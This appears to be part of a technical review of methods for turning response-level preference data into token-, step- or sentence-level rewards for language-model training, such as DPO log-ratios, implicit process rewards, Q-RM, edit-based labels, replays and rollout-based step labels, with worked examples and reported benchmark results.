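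Later work removes some of FRACTAL's limitations. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, used an 8-billion-parameter model that reads each sentence together with everything before it. If Rᵢ is the model's score after sentence i, that sentence's own score is Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁, and the response's score is

R = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁), where the weights wᵢ come from an attention mechanism.

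Qiu and colleagues point out that the intermediate scores cancel when the weights are equal, as they do in potential-based shaping. Unequal weights prevent this. Suppose a response has three sentences and its score starts at 0 and ends at 2. If the changes in score are weighted by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, intermediate scores of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 0.80, while 1.5 and 1 give 0.65. With equal weights, both would give 0.67.

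The weights also come from the preferences, however, so different combinations of weights and sentence scores may fit them equally well. The model was 2.7% better on average than a response-level model on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. This result is evidence about whole responses (the bags), and Qiu and colleagues did not compare the sentence scores with human marks.

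### Training a language model on the scores

Makhija and colleagues also used FRACTAL's scores as dense rewards. On PRM800K, training with FRACTAL's step scores gave 24.2% correct final answers, compared with 18.9% when training with one reward per solution. This is their best evidence that the scores are useful. But they don't report a run with human step labels or one with similarity scores alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from identifying the right steps.

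The results on QA-Feedback are weaker. Training with FRACTAL gave a ROUGE score of 43.2, compared with 42.8 for training on preferences alone. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference answer, and it is not very sensitive here, since Wu and colleagues found similar scores for models that human judges could tell apart.

The April 2024 version by Makhija and colleagues included a run with human sentence labels. ROUGE was 48.96 with preferences, 49.04 with FRACTAL and 49.12 with human labels. Wu and colleagues, whose framework they used, had reported 49.84 after training on preferences alone, well above FRACTAL's score. Wu and colleagues had also reported 48.96 for the model before any reinforcement learning, the same as the later preference score, though this may be a coincidence.

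Makhija and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, judge which answers were more relevant. According to their table, it favoured the model trained on preferences for 62.7% of questions and the FRACTAL model for 37.3%. If the table is correct, FRACTAL clearly lost, but they don't discuss this result, and the two numbers may be in the wrong rows. In an earlier abstract, they claimed a 6% improvement on question answering, which doesn't match the table whether or not the numbers are swapped. They cite the mathematics result instead in the final abstract.

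An appendix compares FRACTAL with ImplicitPRM, one of the methods in the ProcessBench comparison, but gives no numbers. Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that FRACTAL may do worse because it ignores the order of the steps. They also fine-tuned T5-base, an older and weaker model than those used with ImplicitPRM, so even a numerical comparison would not have separated the effect of the scoring method from that of the model.

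## Token rewards taken from models trained only on preferences

Unlike FRACTAL, most methods start from a language model that has learned from preferences between whole responses. Some compare its token probabilities before and after training, some divide a trained reward model's score among the tokens, and some train a new model whose token scores must combine to predict the right preference. Many sets of token scores fit the same preferences, so each method also needs a way to pick one.

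### Log-ratio scores

Training on a reward model usually aims for a high reward R while keeping the model close to a reference model π_ref, the version from before this training. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible model for any R:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for R gives

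R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this relation to do without a separate reward model. Two responses to the same prompt share Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and one can train the language model on the preferences directly. The trained model then doubles as a reward model. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum, to which each token contributes

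r(prefix, token) = β log(π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)).

If training lowers a token's probability from 10% to 2% and β is 0.1, the token scores −0.16.

Being able to split a sum into terms doesn't show that the terms mean anything. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what they mean when the model fits perfectly. Suppose each token has a true reward r* and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula on the totals. Let V(prefix) be the best total still obtainable from a prefix onwards, after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference model. Then

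r(prefix, token) = r*(prefix, token) + V(prefix with the token) − V(prefix).

This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. The theorem shows that every set of token rewards has a reshaped version that a language model can represent as log-ratios, so DPO can fit any preferences that follow the formula. The theorem doesn't show that DPO recovers r*, which no method could do from comparisons of whole responses alone.

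A language model's probabilities must sum to 1 after every prefix, and for a given β and reference model, only one reshaped version meets this requirement. Reinforcement learning researchers call this version the optimal advantage because it measures how much a token changes the best result still achievable.

This choice affects which token gets the blame. Recall the response that dates the fall of the Wall to 1987, where the chance of an acceptable answer was 90% after "The Wall came down", 80% after "on" and 5% after "7". If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then V = β log(1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1)), where p is that chance under the reference model. This gives the following scores:

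| Tokens | Change in chance | Log-ratio, β = 1 | Log-ratio, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| "7" | −0.75 | −0.78 | −0.28 |
| Everything after "7" | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.70 |

Most of the blame falls on the false digit when β = 1, but on the harmless words that follow it when β = 0.1. A small β lets the best model move far from the reference, so after "7" it would almost always correct the error, and continuing without a correction becomes a bigger mistake than the digit itself. The token rewards in all three columns predict the same preferences.

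A negative score is also only weak evidence of a fault, because zero does not separate good tokens from bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average score of tokens sampled from the reference model is −β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is negative whenever training has changed the model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, and then even the chosen responses should have negative scores on average.

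### Implicit process rewards

The same trick works for steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward of a whole solution as a log-ratio and trains it on outcomes. Adding up the token scores within a step then gives a process reward model without any step labels. (The term is used loosely. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also counts methods such as FreePRM as implicit, although FreePRM builds pseudo-labels for the steps from the correctness of the final answer.)

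These scores have an attractive property. Whatever model one uses for π, the running total of the log-ratios up to a prefix equals

β log E[exp(R/β)],

where R is the total for a finished response and the average is over the ways the reference model might continue. The score of a prefix is thus always consistent with the model's own scores for complete responses, even if nobody trained it on prefixes. If those complete scores are wrong, of course, the prefix scores are wrong too.

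The formula causes a problem when the labels are "right" and "wrong", but not when they compare two solutions. The average of exp(R/β) over everything the reference model might write has to be 1, so the totals for a prompt can't all be positive. If the reference model always solves an easy problem, every solution should get a high score, but under this constraint they can't all get one.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that several training objectives beat its baselines on MATH, and that a cross-entropy loss on outcomes did especially well for the resources it used. Adding responses per problem helped more than adding problems. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no further improvement, which could mean that the outcomes already held the same information, that the step labels were too noisy, or that the test wasn't sensitive to better step scores. The earlier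 ProcessBench comparison did directly test how well the method assigns blame, under the name ImplicitPRM, and its 3B version averaged 30.9.

### What the scores look like in practice

Most of the published evidence on DPO's token scores consists of example texts with each token coloured by its score. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and inserted two errors, a "management position" and a salary of 250k instead of the 38k the writer had been offered. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the wrong words distinctive scores and left the others roughly unchanged. They call this a qualitative result and ask for a larger study.

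Other examples are less encouraging. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a response pair where DPO "assigns nearly uniform rewards across tokens", though it gives lower scores to several wrong tokens, such as "13". In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a grade-school mathematics problem where the largest rewards go to line breaks in both the right and wrong answers, while decisive tokens such as "$7" and "$133" get little attention. All three research teams chose their own examples, and two were promoting a replacement for DPO, so the examples don't show how often DPO finds the error.

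Near-uniform scores shouldn't be surprising, though. The log-ratios are unique only if the comparisons cover every response the reference model could write. In real data, almost every long prefix occurs only once. Training can then lower the probability of a rejected response by making each of its tokens slightly less likely and shifting the lost probability to tokens that never appear in the data.

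In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare log-ratio rewards, which they call implicit, with explicit reward models that compute a score from the internal state at the end of the response. Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss.

When an explicit model learns from a preference, it raises the score of a new response if the response's internal state is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Responses with the same meaning tend to have similar states, so the change in score extends to other wordings. An implicit model's update also depends on which tokens appear. If a new response uses a different word in place of one in the chosen response, its score can fall even though the two responses mean the same thing.

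Suppose the reference model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 20%. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" might change these to 78%, 17% and 4%. "Sure" loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to 1, the same requirement that made the token scores unique. With β = 1, "Sure" scores −0.55, even though no labeller assigned it any blame.

Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the internal states stay fixed, an implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the internal states separate good from bad. They also used four small models to train both kinds to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement. Both kinds were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit ones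 nearly reversed the preference and were right only about 2% of the time.

Realistic data gave less extreme results. The table shows average accuracy at picking the better response for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
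| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did better when the chat-trained models moved to mathematics and code, so they aren't worse at everything. The study doesn't explain why.

It does rule out the popular explanation that the gap exists because an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a puzzle about finding a route through a graph, implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time without being able to produce a single one. Removing the reference model didn't close the gap either, which counts somewhat against Chen and colleagues' complaint that the reference model is a main source of bad token scores.

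These accuracies are all for whole responses. But an implicit reward model scores a response by adding up its token scores, so if it ranks a paraphrase wrongly, some of those token scores must be misleading too.

### Dropping the language model's probabilities

Chen and colleagues argue that a confident model can give a high probability to a wrong answer, so one network shouldn't both write text and score it. Their alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), is a separate network that gives each token a number Z(prefix, token). It assumes that preferences depend on averages:

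P(A beats B) = σ(β(mean Z over A − mean Z over B) − γ),

where γ is a constant, such as 2.

They start from a model whose probabilities sum to 1 after every prefix, like DPO's. Computing those sums takes a lot of computation, so they drop them. They justify this by assuming that the ideal model is almost certain of its next token, which would make the dropped terms close to zero. The assumption fits arithmetic better than prose, where a model could write either "the Wall" or "the Berlin Wall".

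The shortcut also removes what made the scores unique, so credit can again move between the tokens of a response without changing any prediction. Chen and colleagues prove that, for computing advantages, the ideal model's Z is equivalent to its Q-function, the expected future reward after each token. But the simplified loss does not make the trained network converge on that Z instead of a reshaped one, so which one it learns depends on its architecture and starting point.

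Compared with training on one reward per response, training with Q-RM raised the share of mathematics problems solved at the first attempt by 5.85 points with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 4.70 with another, and it converged 12 times faster on GSM8K. The ordinary reward model could be better than Q-RM at picking the preferred response and still train a worse language model, so accuracy on bags was a poor guide to how useful the instance scores were. As evidence of token-level blame, the paper shows more coloured text, in which Q-RM gives a high score to a correct "0.05" and a low score to a wrong "$135".

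Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, has no aggregation rule at all. It applies the response's preference at every position:

P(token t of A beats token t of B) = σ(S(A's prefix, A's token) − S(B's prefix, B's token)).

In the Berlin Wall pair, A starts "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, hours after" and B starts "The Wall came down on 9 November 1987. Crowds crossed". Since A won, TBPO treats "Berlin" as preferred to "Wall" at the second position and "fell" to "down" at the fourth. It correctly treats the "9" of 1989 as preferred to the "7" of 1987 at the ninth, but only because the year happens to be at the same position in both responses. It also treats "hours" as preferred to "Crowds" at the eleventh, although neither word is at fault.

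This is label copying for preferences, and it has the same weakness. "Crowds" comes after the false year, so it will tend to lose there regardless of its own quality. Nguyen and colleagues add a correction because the two tokens follow different prefixes. In one version, they split S into the token's log-ratio and a value for the prefix, which a small extra network learns. If the winning prefix is already better, the correction gives less of the credit to the next token. In another version, they add back the Kullback–Leibler term that made DPO's average scores negative.

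Separating a token's effect from its prefix's requires several different tokens after the same prefix, which real data rarely provide. The paper proves that its method finds the best model under its token-level formula, given enough capacity, but the proof assumes that the preference holds at every position. The reported gains in instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation measure the trained model's performance, not the accuracy of the token scores.

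### Dividing up a finished reward model's score

Another approach keeps an ordinary reward model and asks how much each token changed its output. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, a method later renamed RED, run the reward model on every prefix and give each token the difference:

r_t = R(prefix with token t) − R(prefix before token t).

The differences between the reward model's scores for consecutive prefixes add up to the response's score minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The aggregation rule is therefore a sum, and the prefix scores are the potential.

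The next table applies the difference rule to two made-up reward models, using the response "The Wall fell in 1987." A finished answer scores 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Model P scores a prefix by the average score of the answers likely to follow it. Model F was trained only on finished responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are arbitrary.

| Text so far ends with | P's score | P's difference | F's score | F's difference |
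|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.8 | – | 0.0 | – |
| "The" | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "Wall" | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| "fell" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "in" | 0.8 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| "198" | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| "7" | −0.9 | −1.7 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| "." | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

With model P, nearly all the blame goes to "7". Model F has learned that answers shouldn't break off in the middle, so it gives a high score to "The Wall fell", which could be a complete sentence, and a low score to "The Wall fell in". The difference rule then assigns the most blame to "in" and a little credit to "7". Both models give the same score to every finished response, so no preference label could distinguish them.

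Qiu and colleagues found signs of this problem when they used the difference rule to split an ordinary reward model's score among sentences and trained a language model on the result. A model trained with their own sentence-level rewards beat the split-score model in 76.5% of comparisons, but beat a model trained with a single reward per response in only 58.5%, so splitting the score had made the trained model worse. With a correction for length, the figures were 59.5% and 51.4%. They conclude that reward models trained on full responses make errors on incomplete ones.

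But the rule helped when Li and colleagues used it on tokens. On a question-answering data set, with GPT-4 as the judge, their model beat the starting model in 59.5% of comparisons and lost 20.5%. A model given standard training won 37.5% and lost 38.0%. Errors on unfinished text alone can't easily explain the contradiction, because a prefix that stops at the end of a sentence looks more like a finished response than one that stops mid-sentence. The two experiments also used different models, data and training algorithms. Shaping preserves the best policy even when the token scores are poor, so the gains don't prove that the tokens were scored correctly.

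The difference rule considers tokens only in the order they were written. Suppose a judge takes off a point when a response gives both a private person's name and their address. If the name comes first, the rule gives the name 0 and the address −1. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added, so the name and the address would each get −0.5. However, the reward model then has to score texts with arbitrary gaps, which are even less like its training data than prefixes are. A 19-token response also has 524,288 possible subsets of tokens, so practical methods approximate the values.

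Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, compared two of these approximations, SHAP and LIME. Both mask out tokens and fit a linear model to the resulting scores. The researchers also tested a method by Chan and colleagues (2024) that divides the reward in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting point, adjusted for length:

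| Reward | HH-RLHF data | UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|
| One per response | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention weights | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned mixture | 56.3% | 64.8% |

SHAP beat attention on one data set and did worse than a single reward on the other. The ranking would probably be more stable if these numbers measured how accurately each method assigns blame.

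Koo and colleagues' way of turning attributions into rewards is also doubtful. They apply a softmax, which makes every share positive, and multiply the shares by the response's reward. This makes sense for a good response but not for a bad one. Suppose "The Wall fell in 1987." has a reward of −1, with an attribution of −1.6 for "7" and 0.1 for each of the other six tokens. The softmax gives "7" a share of 3% and the others 16% each. Multiplying these shares by −1 gives the false digit the least blame in the sentence. Attention weights are also positive and have the same problem.

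In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Chen behind Q-RM) call deriving token rewards from a single score for the whole response "ill-posed" and say that stable training matters more to them than precise allocation. Their method rewrites each sentence in several ways, measures how the reward changes, and uses a bargaining formula to divide the total among the sentences. A small network, trained at the same time as the language model and without token labels, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. All the shares are positive here as well, so even a sound sentence in a rejected response gets some of the blame.

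### Learning the scores with an aggregation rule

The remaining methods build the aggregation rule into training, as FRACTAL does. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a network that gives every token a score between 0 and 1. For each task, they choose a sum, an average, a soft maximum or a soft minimum as the rule.

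Because the scores are never negative, a sum favours long responses. Ten tokens scoring 0.5 each beat five scoring 0.9, by 5.0 to 4.5, while an average reverses the order. A maximum may suit a task like writing a short prompt that makes another model classify text well, because one key word may matter more than several mediocre ones. The soft minimum comes closest to the standard assumption, because it makes a response about as good as its worst token.

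The soft versions don't remove the effect of length completely. Apart from a scaling constant, the soft maximum is

β log Σ exp(r_t/β).

If all T tokens have the same score r, the soft maximum is r + β log T and the soft minimum is r − β log T, so doubling the length changes the result by 0.69β. A large β therefore brings back a preference for long responses under the soft maximum, or short ones under the soft minimum, and the token scores then have to compensate for it.

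Yang and colleagues tested their method on prompt writing and summarisation by measuring how well the trained models performed. The choice of rule determines which tokens get the blame, as the choice of pooling function does.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored segments instead of tokens because a fragment of a word has little meaning by itself. A new segment begins wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, as measured by its entropy. The reward model scores each segment and is trained so that the average of these scores predicts the preference. When training the language model, they split each segment's score evenly among its tokens.

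Starting segments where the model is unsure makes confident mistakes harder to locate. If the model is unsure of the year, "7" may start its own segment and can be blamed alone. If it is confidently wrong, "7" belongs to a segment such as "on 9 November 1987", and a segment score of −1 is split into −0.2 for each of the five tokens. The reward model also learns from the average of the segment scores, but the language model is then trained to maximise their sum. A response with six segments scoring 0.5 each has the same average as one with three such segments, but twice the sum. However, Yin and colleagues adjust the scores for their position in the response before using them.

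In January 2025, Yang and colleagues published some results from this follow-up for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Compared with one reward per response, dense rewards raised the score from 40.8 to 45.8 on AlpacaEval 2, from 36.6 to 49.3 on Arena-Hard, and only from 7.76 to 7.93 on MT-Bench. All three tests use a language model to judge complete responses.

On RewardBench, the sentence-level model by Qiu and colleagues, which takes a weighted sum of score differences, picked the better response 80.7% of the time. A response-level model did so 78.0% of the time, and a token-level model that added up token scores, following Yang and colleagues, was the least accurate at 76.4%.

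Qiu and colleagues also varied the rule while keeping sentences as the unit. Accuracy was 78.00% when they averaged the differences, so that the intermediate scores cancelled, and 78.09% when they averaged the model's outputs at the ends of the sentences. The two differed much more as dense rewards. In comparisons with the full method, the language model trained on the averaged differences won 24.8% of the time and the one trained on the averaged outputs won 40.1%. This is indirect evidence that models with nearly the same accuracy on bags had learned very different instance scores. To illustrate that the scores are right, Qiu and colleagues show one piece of advice to a struggling student, in which their model rewards two practical suggestions and penalises an unhelpful complaint.

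The table lists what each method relies on to choose one allocation, and what evidence its scores have faced.

| Method | Unit | Aggregation rule | What fixes the allocation | Test of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO log-ratios | Token | Sum | Probabilities that sum to 1, β and the reference model | Coloured examples, with mixed results |
| Implicit process rewards | Step | Sum | The same as for DPO | Human marks of the first wrong step (ProcessBench) |
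| Q-RM | Token | Average | The network and its training | Coloured examples; otherwise downstream |
| TBPO | Token | None; the preference applies at every position | A learned value or correction for each prefix | Downstream |
| R3HF (RED) | Token | Sum of differences | The reward model's scores for unfinished text | Downstream |
| Attention weights | Token | Positive shares of the total | The reward model's attention | Downstream |
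| SHAP and LIME | Token | Positive shares of the total | The reward model's scores for text with gaps | Downstream |
| S2T-RLHF | Sentence, then token | Positive shares of the total | A bargaining formula and a small network | Downstream |
| Yang and colleagues | Token | Sum, average, soft maximum or soft minimum | The chosen rule and the network | Downstream |
| Yin and colleagues | Segment | Average | The entropy cut-off, the network and an even split within segments | Downstream |
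| Qiu and colleagues | Sentence | Weighted sum of differences | Weights learned from the same preferences | One coloured example; otherwise downstream |

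## Extra evidence about tokens: edits, replays, rollouts and human marks

When two sets of token scores predict every preference equally well, we need another kind of evidence to choose between them. Researchers have tried changing part of a response, rereading it with extra information in the prompt, finishing a partial response many times, and asking people to mark the text. These methods all narrow down the possible scores, but they measure different kinds of blame.

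### Changing one span

Suppose every training answer that dates the fall of the Wall to 1987 also mentions crowds, so the labels can't separate "7" from "Crowds". An editor takes response B, "The Wall came down on 9 November 1987. Crowds crossed into West Berlin that same night.", and changes only the "7" to a "9". Labellers prefer the edited version 88% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2. If each token has a fixed score, everything except the digit cancels and

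w₉ − w₇ = 2.

"Crowds" appears in both versions, so it can't explain the preference. If the judge instead accepts or rejects each version separately, and accepts the edited one, then "Crowds" is not at fault under the "at least one" rule.

The edit settles less when scores can depend on the whole prefix. The eight tokens before the digit still cancel, because their prefixes are the same in both versions. But the ten tokens after it now follow a different prefix, so

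2 = r("9") − r("7") + the total change in the ten later scores.

Shaping can still move blame from "7" to "Crowds" without changing this total. The comparison determines only how much changing the digit affected the judge's score while the other words stayed the same.

Two methods from 2024 use edits on a large scale by having a language model make them. In *TLCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) show GPT-4 a chosen and a rejected response and ask for the smallest changes that would improve the rejected one. They label the tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced as bad, the tokens it put in as good, and the rest as neutral. A smaller model learns to predict these labels. If it assigns a token a probability p of being good, the token's reward is 2p − 1, so a token with p near 0.5 gets a reward near zero.

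Training on these rewards gave 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.68 for one reward per response. Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 gave 4.89. Yoon and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on the edited pairs, to check whether GPT-4's help alone explained the gain. This gave 4.21, so here the edits helped as token labels but not as extra preference pairs.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. They had Claude 2 edit the rejected responses and trained a reward model whose token scores average to the response's score. To simplify the loss, they assumed that unchanged tokens keep the same reward, which rules out moving blame from "7" to "Crowds". A model trained with these rewards beat a reference model 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for standard training. But using an ordinary reward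 model trained on the same edits gave 51.2%, and each figure has an error of 1.8 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the edited pairs rather than from scoring tokens. The two experiments used different data and editors, and Xu and colleagues also used Claude as the judge, which may have favoured Claude's own edits.

Neither experiment tests whether the edited tokens are the faulty ones. An illustration from Xu and colleagues suggests that they often aren't. The original answer lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, but the third should be aluminium. The edit corrects this, but it also replaces a later sentence about iron's role in rocks and the Earth's magnetic field, so labels taken from the edit would mark that sentence as faulty even though most of it is true. The labels would also miss an error that the edit leaves in, the claim that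 silicon, an element, is a mineral group.

Yoon and colleagues report that their model predicts token labels with 81.4% accuracy, but those labels come from GPT-4's edits. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common label occurs. In one of their examples, the model marks "samoosa" as bad, apparently as a misspelling, though it is the usual spelling in South Africa.

Labels from edits work sensibly for omissions. If the editor adds a mention of the press conference, the new words are labeled good and no word in the original is labeled bad. Contradictions are harder, because the editor can fix the story about Mara by changing either of the conflicting sentences, and whichever one it changes will be labeled bad.

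When an editor changes several spans, undoing the changes one at a time and asking the judge again may produce a half-repaired answer that is worse than the original, such as one that lists aluminium and then discusses iron. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, where they repair a response one span at a time.

### Rereading with extra information

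A replay leaves the response unchanged and changes the prompt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, prompt a model to rewrite an answer, once to make it better and once to make it worse. The model doesn't write anything. Instead, the researchers read off the probability of each original token under the two prompts. If these are a and b, the token's score is

σ(log(a/b)) − 0.5 = a/(a + b) − 0.5.

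If "7" has a probability of 2% under the "better" prompt and 30% under the "worse" prompt, it scores −0.44. A token that is equally likely under both prompts scores zero. During preference training, an extra term pulls DPO's log-ratios towards these scores.

The preference labels don't determine whether "7" or "Crowds" is to blame, so the choice depends on the model's own knowledge. This measures error according to what the model knows, regardless of what the labeller objected to. A model that doesn't know when the Wall fell would probably give "7" similar probabilities under both prompts, which would leave the choice unresolved.

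With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the extra term raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% to 50.8% and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 35.9% to 40.3%. Using token scores from a finished DPO model instead gave 49.8% and 36.9%, so most of the AlpacaEval 2 gain came without new evidence about tokens. Zhou and colleagues checked the token scores on only three examples and acknowledge having no quantitative test.

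Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, add information that the model might not have. Their method, MRTPO, is for responses that several programs check, such as a database query that must have the right format, run without errors and return the right result. Each checker has its own information, such as an error message or a reference query. MRTPO feeds the response through the model with all of this information in the prompt, then again without one checker's part, and compares the predictions at each token:

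q_t = √(JS(p_t, p′_t) / ln 2).

Here p_t and p′_t are the two distributions over the next token, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so q_t runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. The token's share of that checker's reward then has the weight

w_t = 0.5 + 0.5 · q_t / (average q).

A token with five times the average distance gets a weight of 3, and one with zero distance gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the response's total doesn't change. In the Berlin Wall example, adding the correct year to the prompt should change the prediction at "7" far more than at "West". The distance has no sign, so it shows only where the added information matters. The checker's verdict determines whether the token gets credit or blame.

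MRTPO has been tested better than most methods because some checkers examine only a known part of the response, such as the closing phrase. The table uses 192 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column comes from the weight formula and ignores a cap that sometimes applies in training.

| Requirement | Share of tokens the checker reads | Share of distance on them | Share of credit or blame on them |
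|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | 4.4% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Title | 3.2% | 24.5% | 14% |
| Keyword | 2.7% | 8.6% | 6% |
| All satisfied requirements | 10.1% | 27.6% | 19% |
| All violated requirements | 9.5% | 17.7% | 14% |

This is better than spreading the reward evenly, but most of the reward still goes elsewhere. The method also locates blame less well than credit, partly because violations are often omissions. When quotation marks are missing, the distance moves to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. That is a reasonable place to put the blame, even though the checker found nothing there.

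On IFBench, a test of following instructions, MRTPO beat an even spread of weight across tokens by 2.4 points with one model and 3.2 with another. In the database task, average accuracy was 73.2% with MRTPO, 71.6% with an even spread and 71.0% when the researchers shuffled MRTPO's weights among the tokens, so the gain depended on which tokens got the weight. Replays made each training step 10% to 20% slower. The method can't locate blame for a property like length, since no information in the prompt would single out particular tokens.

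*CoCA* (2026) usefully separates how much credit or blame each criterion earns from how to divide it among the tokens. A replay addresses only the division. (In *Using Experience Twice* (2026), the replay inserts a rubric, a list of criteria, before each turn of an agent's run.)

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to predict which tokens are relevant to each criterion. A language model labeled the 62,714 training examples by picking out the relevant passages. GPT-5.2 created some of the violations by rewriting good responses with the smallest change that would break one criterion. As in MRTPO, the verdict on the criterion determines whether relevant tokens are rewarded or penalized.

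The labelling rules limit what this model can learn about blame. No token counts as relevant if a required element is missing, and every token does if a criterion concerns the whole response. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for capital letters throughout, and the response uses lower case for part of a sentence. The model marks every word as relevant, so the lower-case words get no more blame than the rest.

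Only case studies like this one have tested the token scores in *Rubrics to Tokens*. The trained models satisfied every criterion in a prompt 2.5 percentage points more often, on average, than the strongest baselines. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 83.0% accuracy on the IFEval benchmark with equal token weights and 70.4% with random ones. On IFBench, it reached 33.0% with either, so a benchmark result can stay the same even when the token scores are meaningless.

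### Finishing the response many times

Rollouts measure the potential Φ, which comparisons do not determine, by counting how often a model succeeds from a given prefix. The effect of a token or step on what follows is the change in this success rate when it is added to the prefix.

The Math-Shepherd solutions have step labels made this way. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, describe the usual rule, which labels a step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. With a success rate of c and k completions, that happens with probability 1 − (1 − c)^k:

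| Step | Success rate | Labelled correct, 8 completions | Labelled correct, 64 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but a weak model often fails later | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Correct, on a very hard problem | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| Wrong, and the model seldom recovers | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| Wrong, but a strong model often recovers | 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Sampling more completions means fewer correct steps get marked wrong, but also that more wrong steps get marked correct. Using the success rate as the score doesn't solve this, because the wrong step scores 30% with a strong model and the correct step scores only 10% with a weak one.

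These results are mistakes only when someone uses them to label errors rather than to measure a step's effect. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), which masks tokens to measure their importance, makes the same distinction between correctness and causal contribution.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares rollout labels with human labels on the PRM800K test set. Seven models each generated eight completions per step, and the resulting labels matched the human labels for 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model. Larger models were no more accurate. Labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model matched for 65.5% of steps, compared with 63.1% for a 32-billion-parameter general model.

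To correct for misleading successes, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful completion and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step in question. With the larger of two judges, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%. They then trained a reward model on the filtered labels, replaced any label that strongly conflicted with the model's predictions, and trained again. On ProcessBench, the average F1 score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after retraining. Filtering can't fix the labels of correct steps that look wrong, because a later failure doesn't show whether an earlier step was sound.

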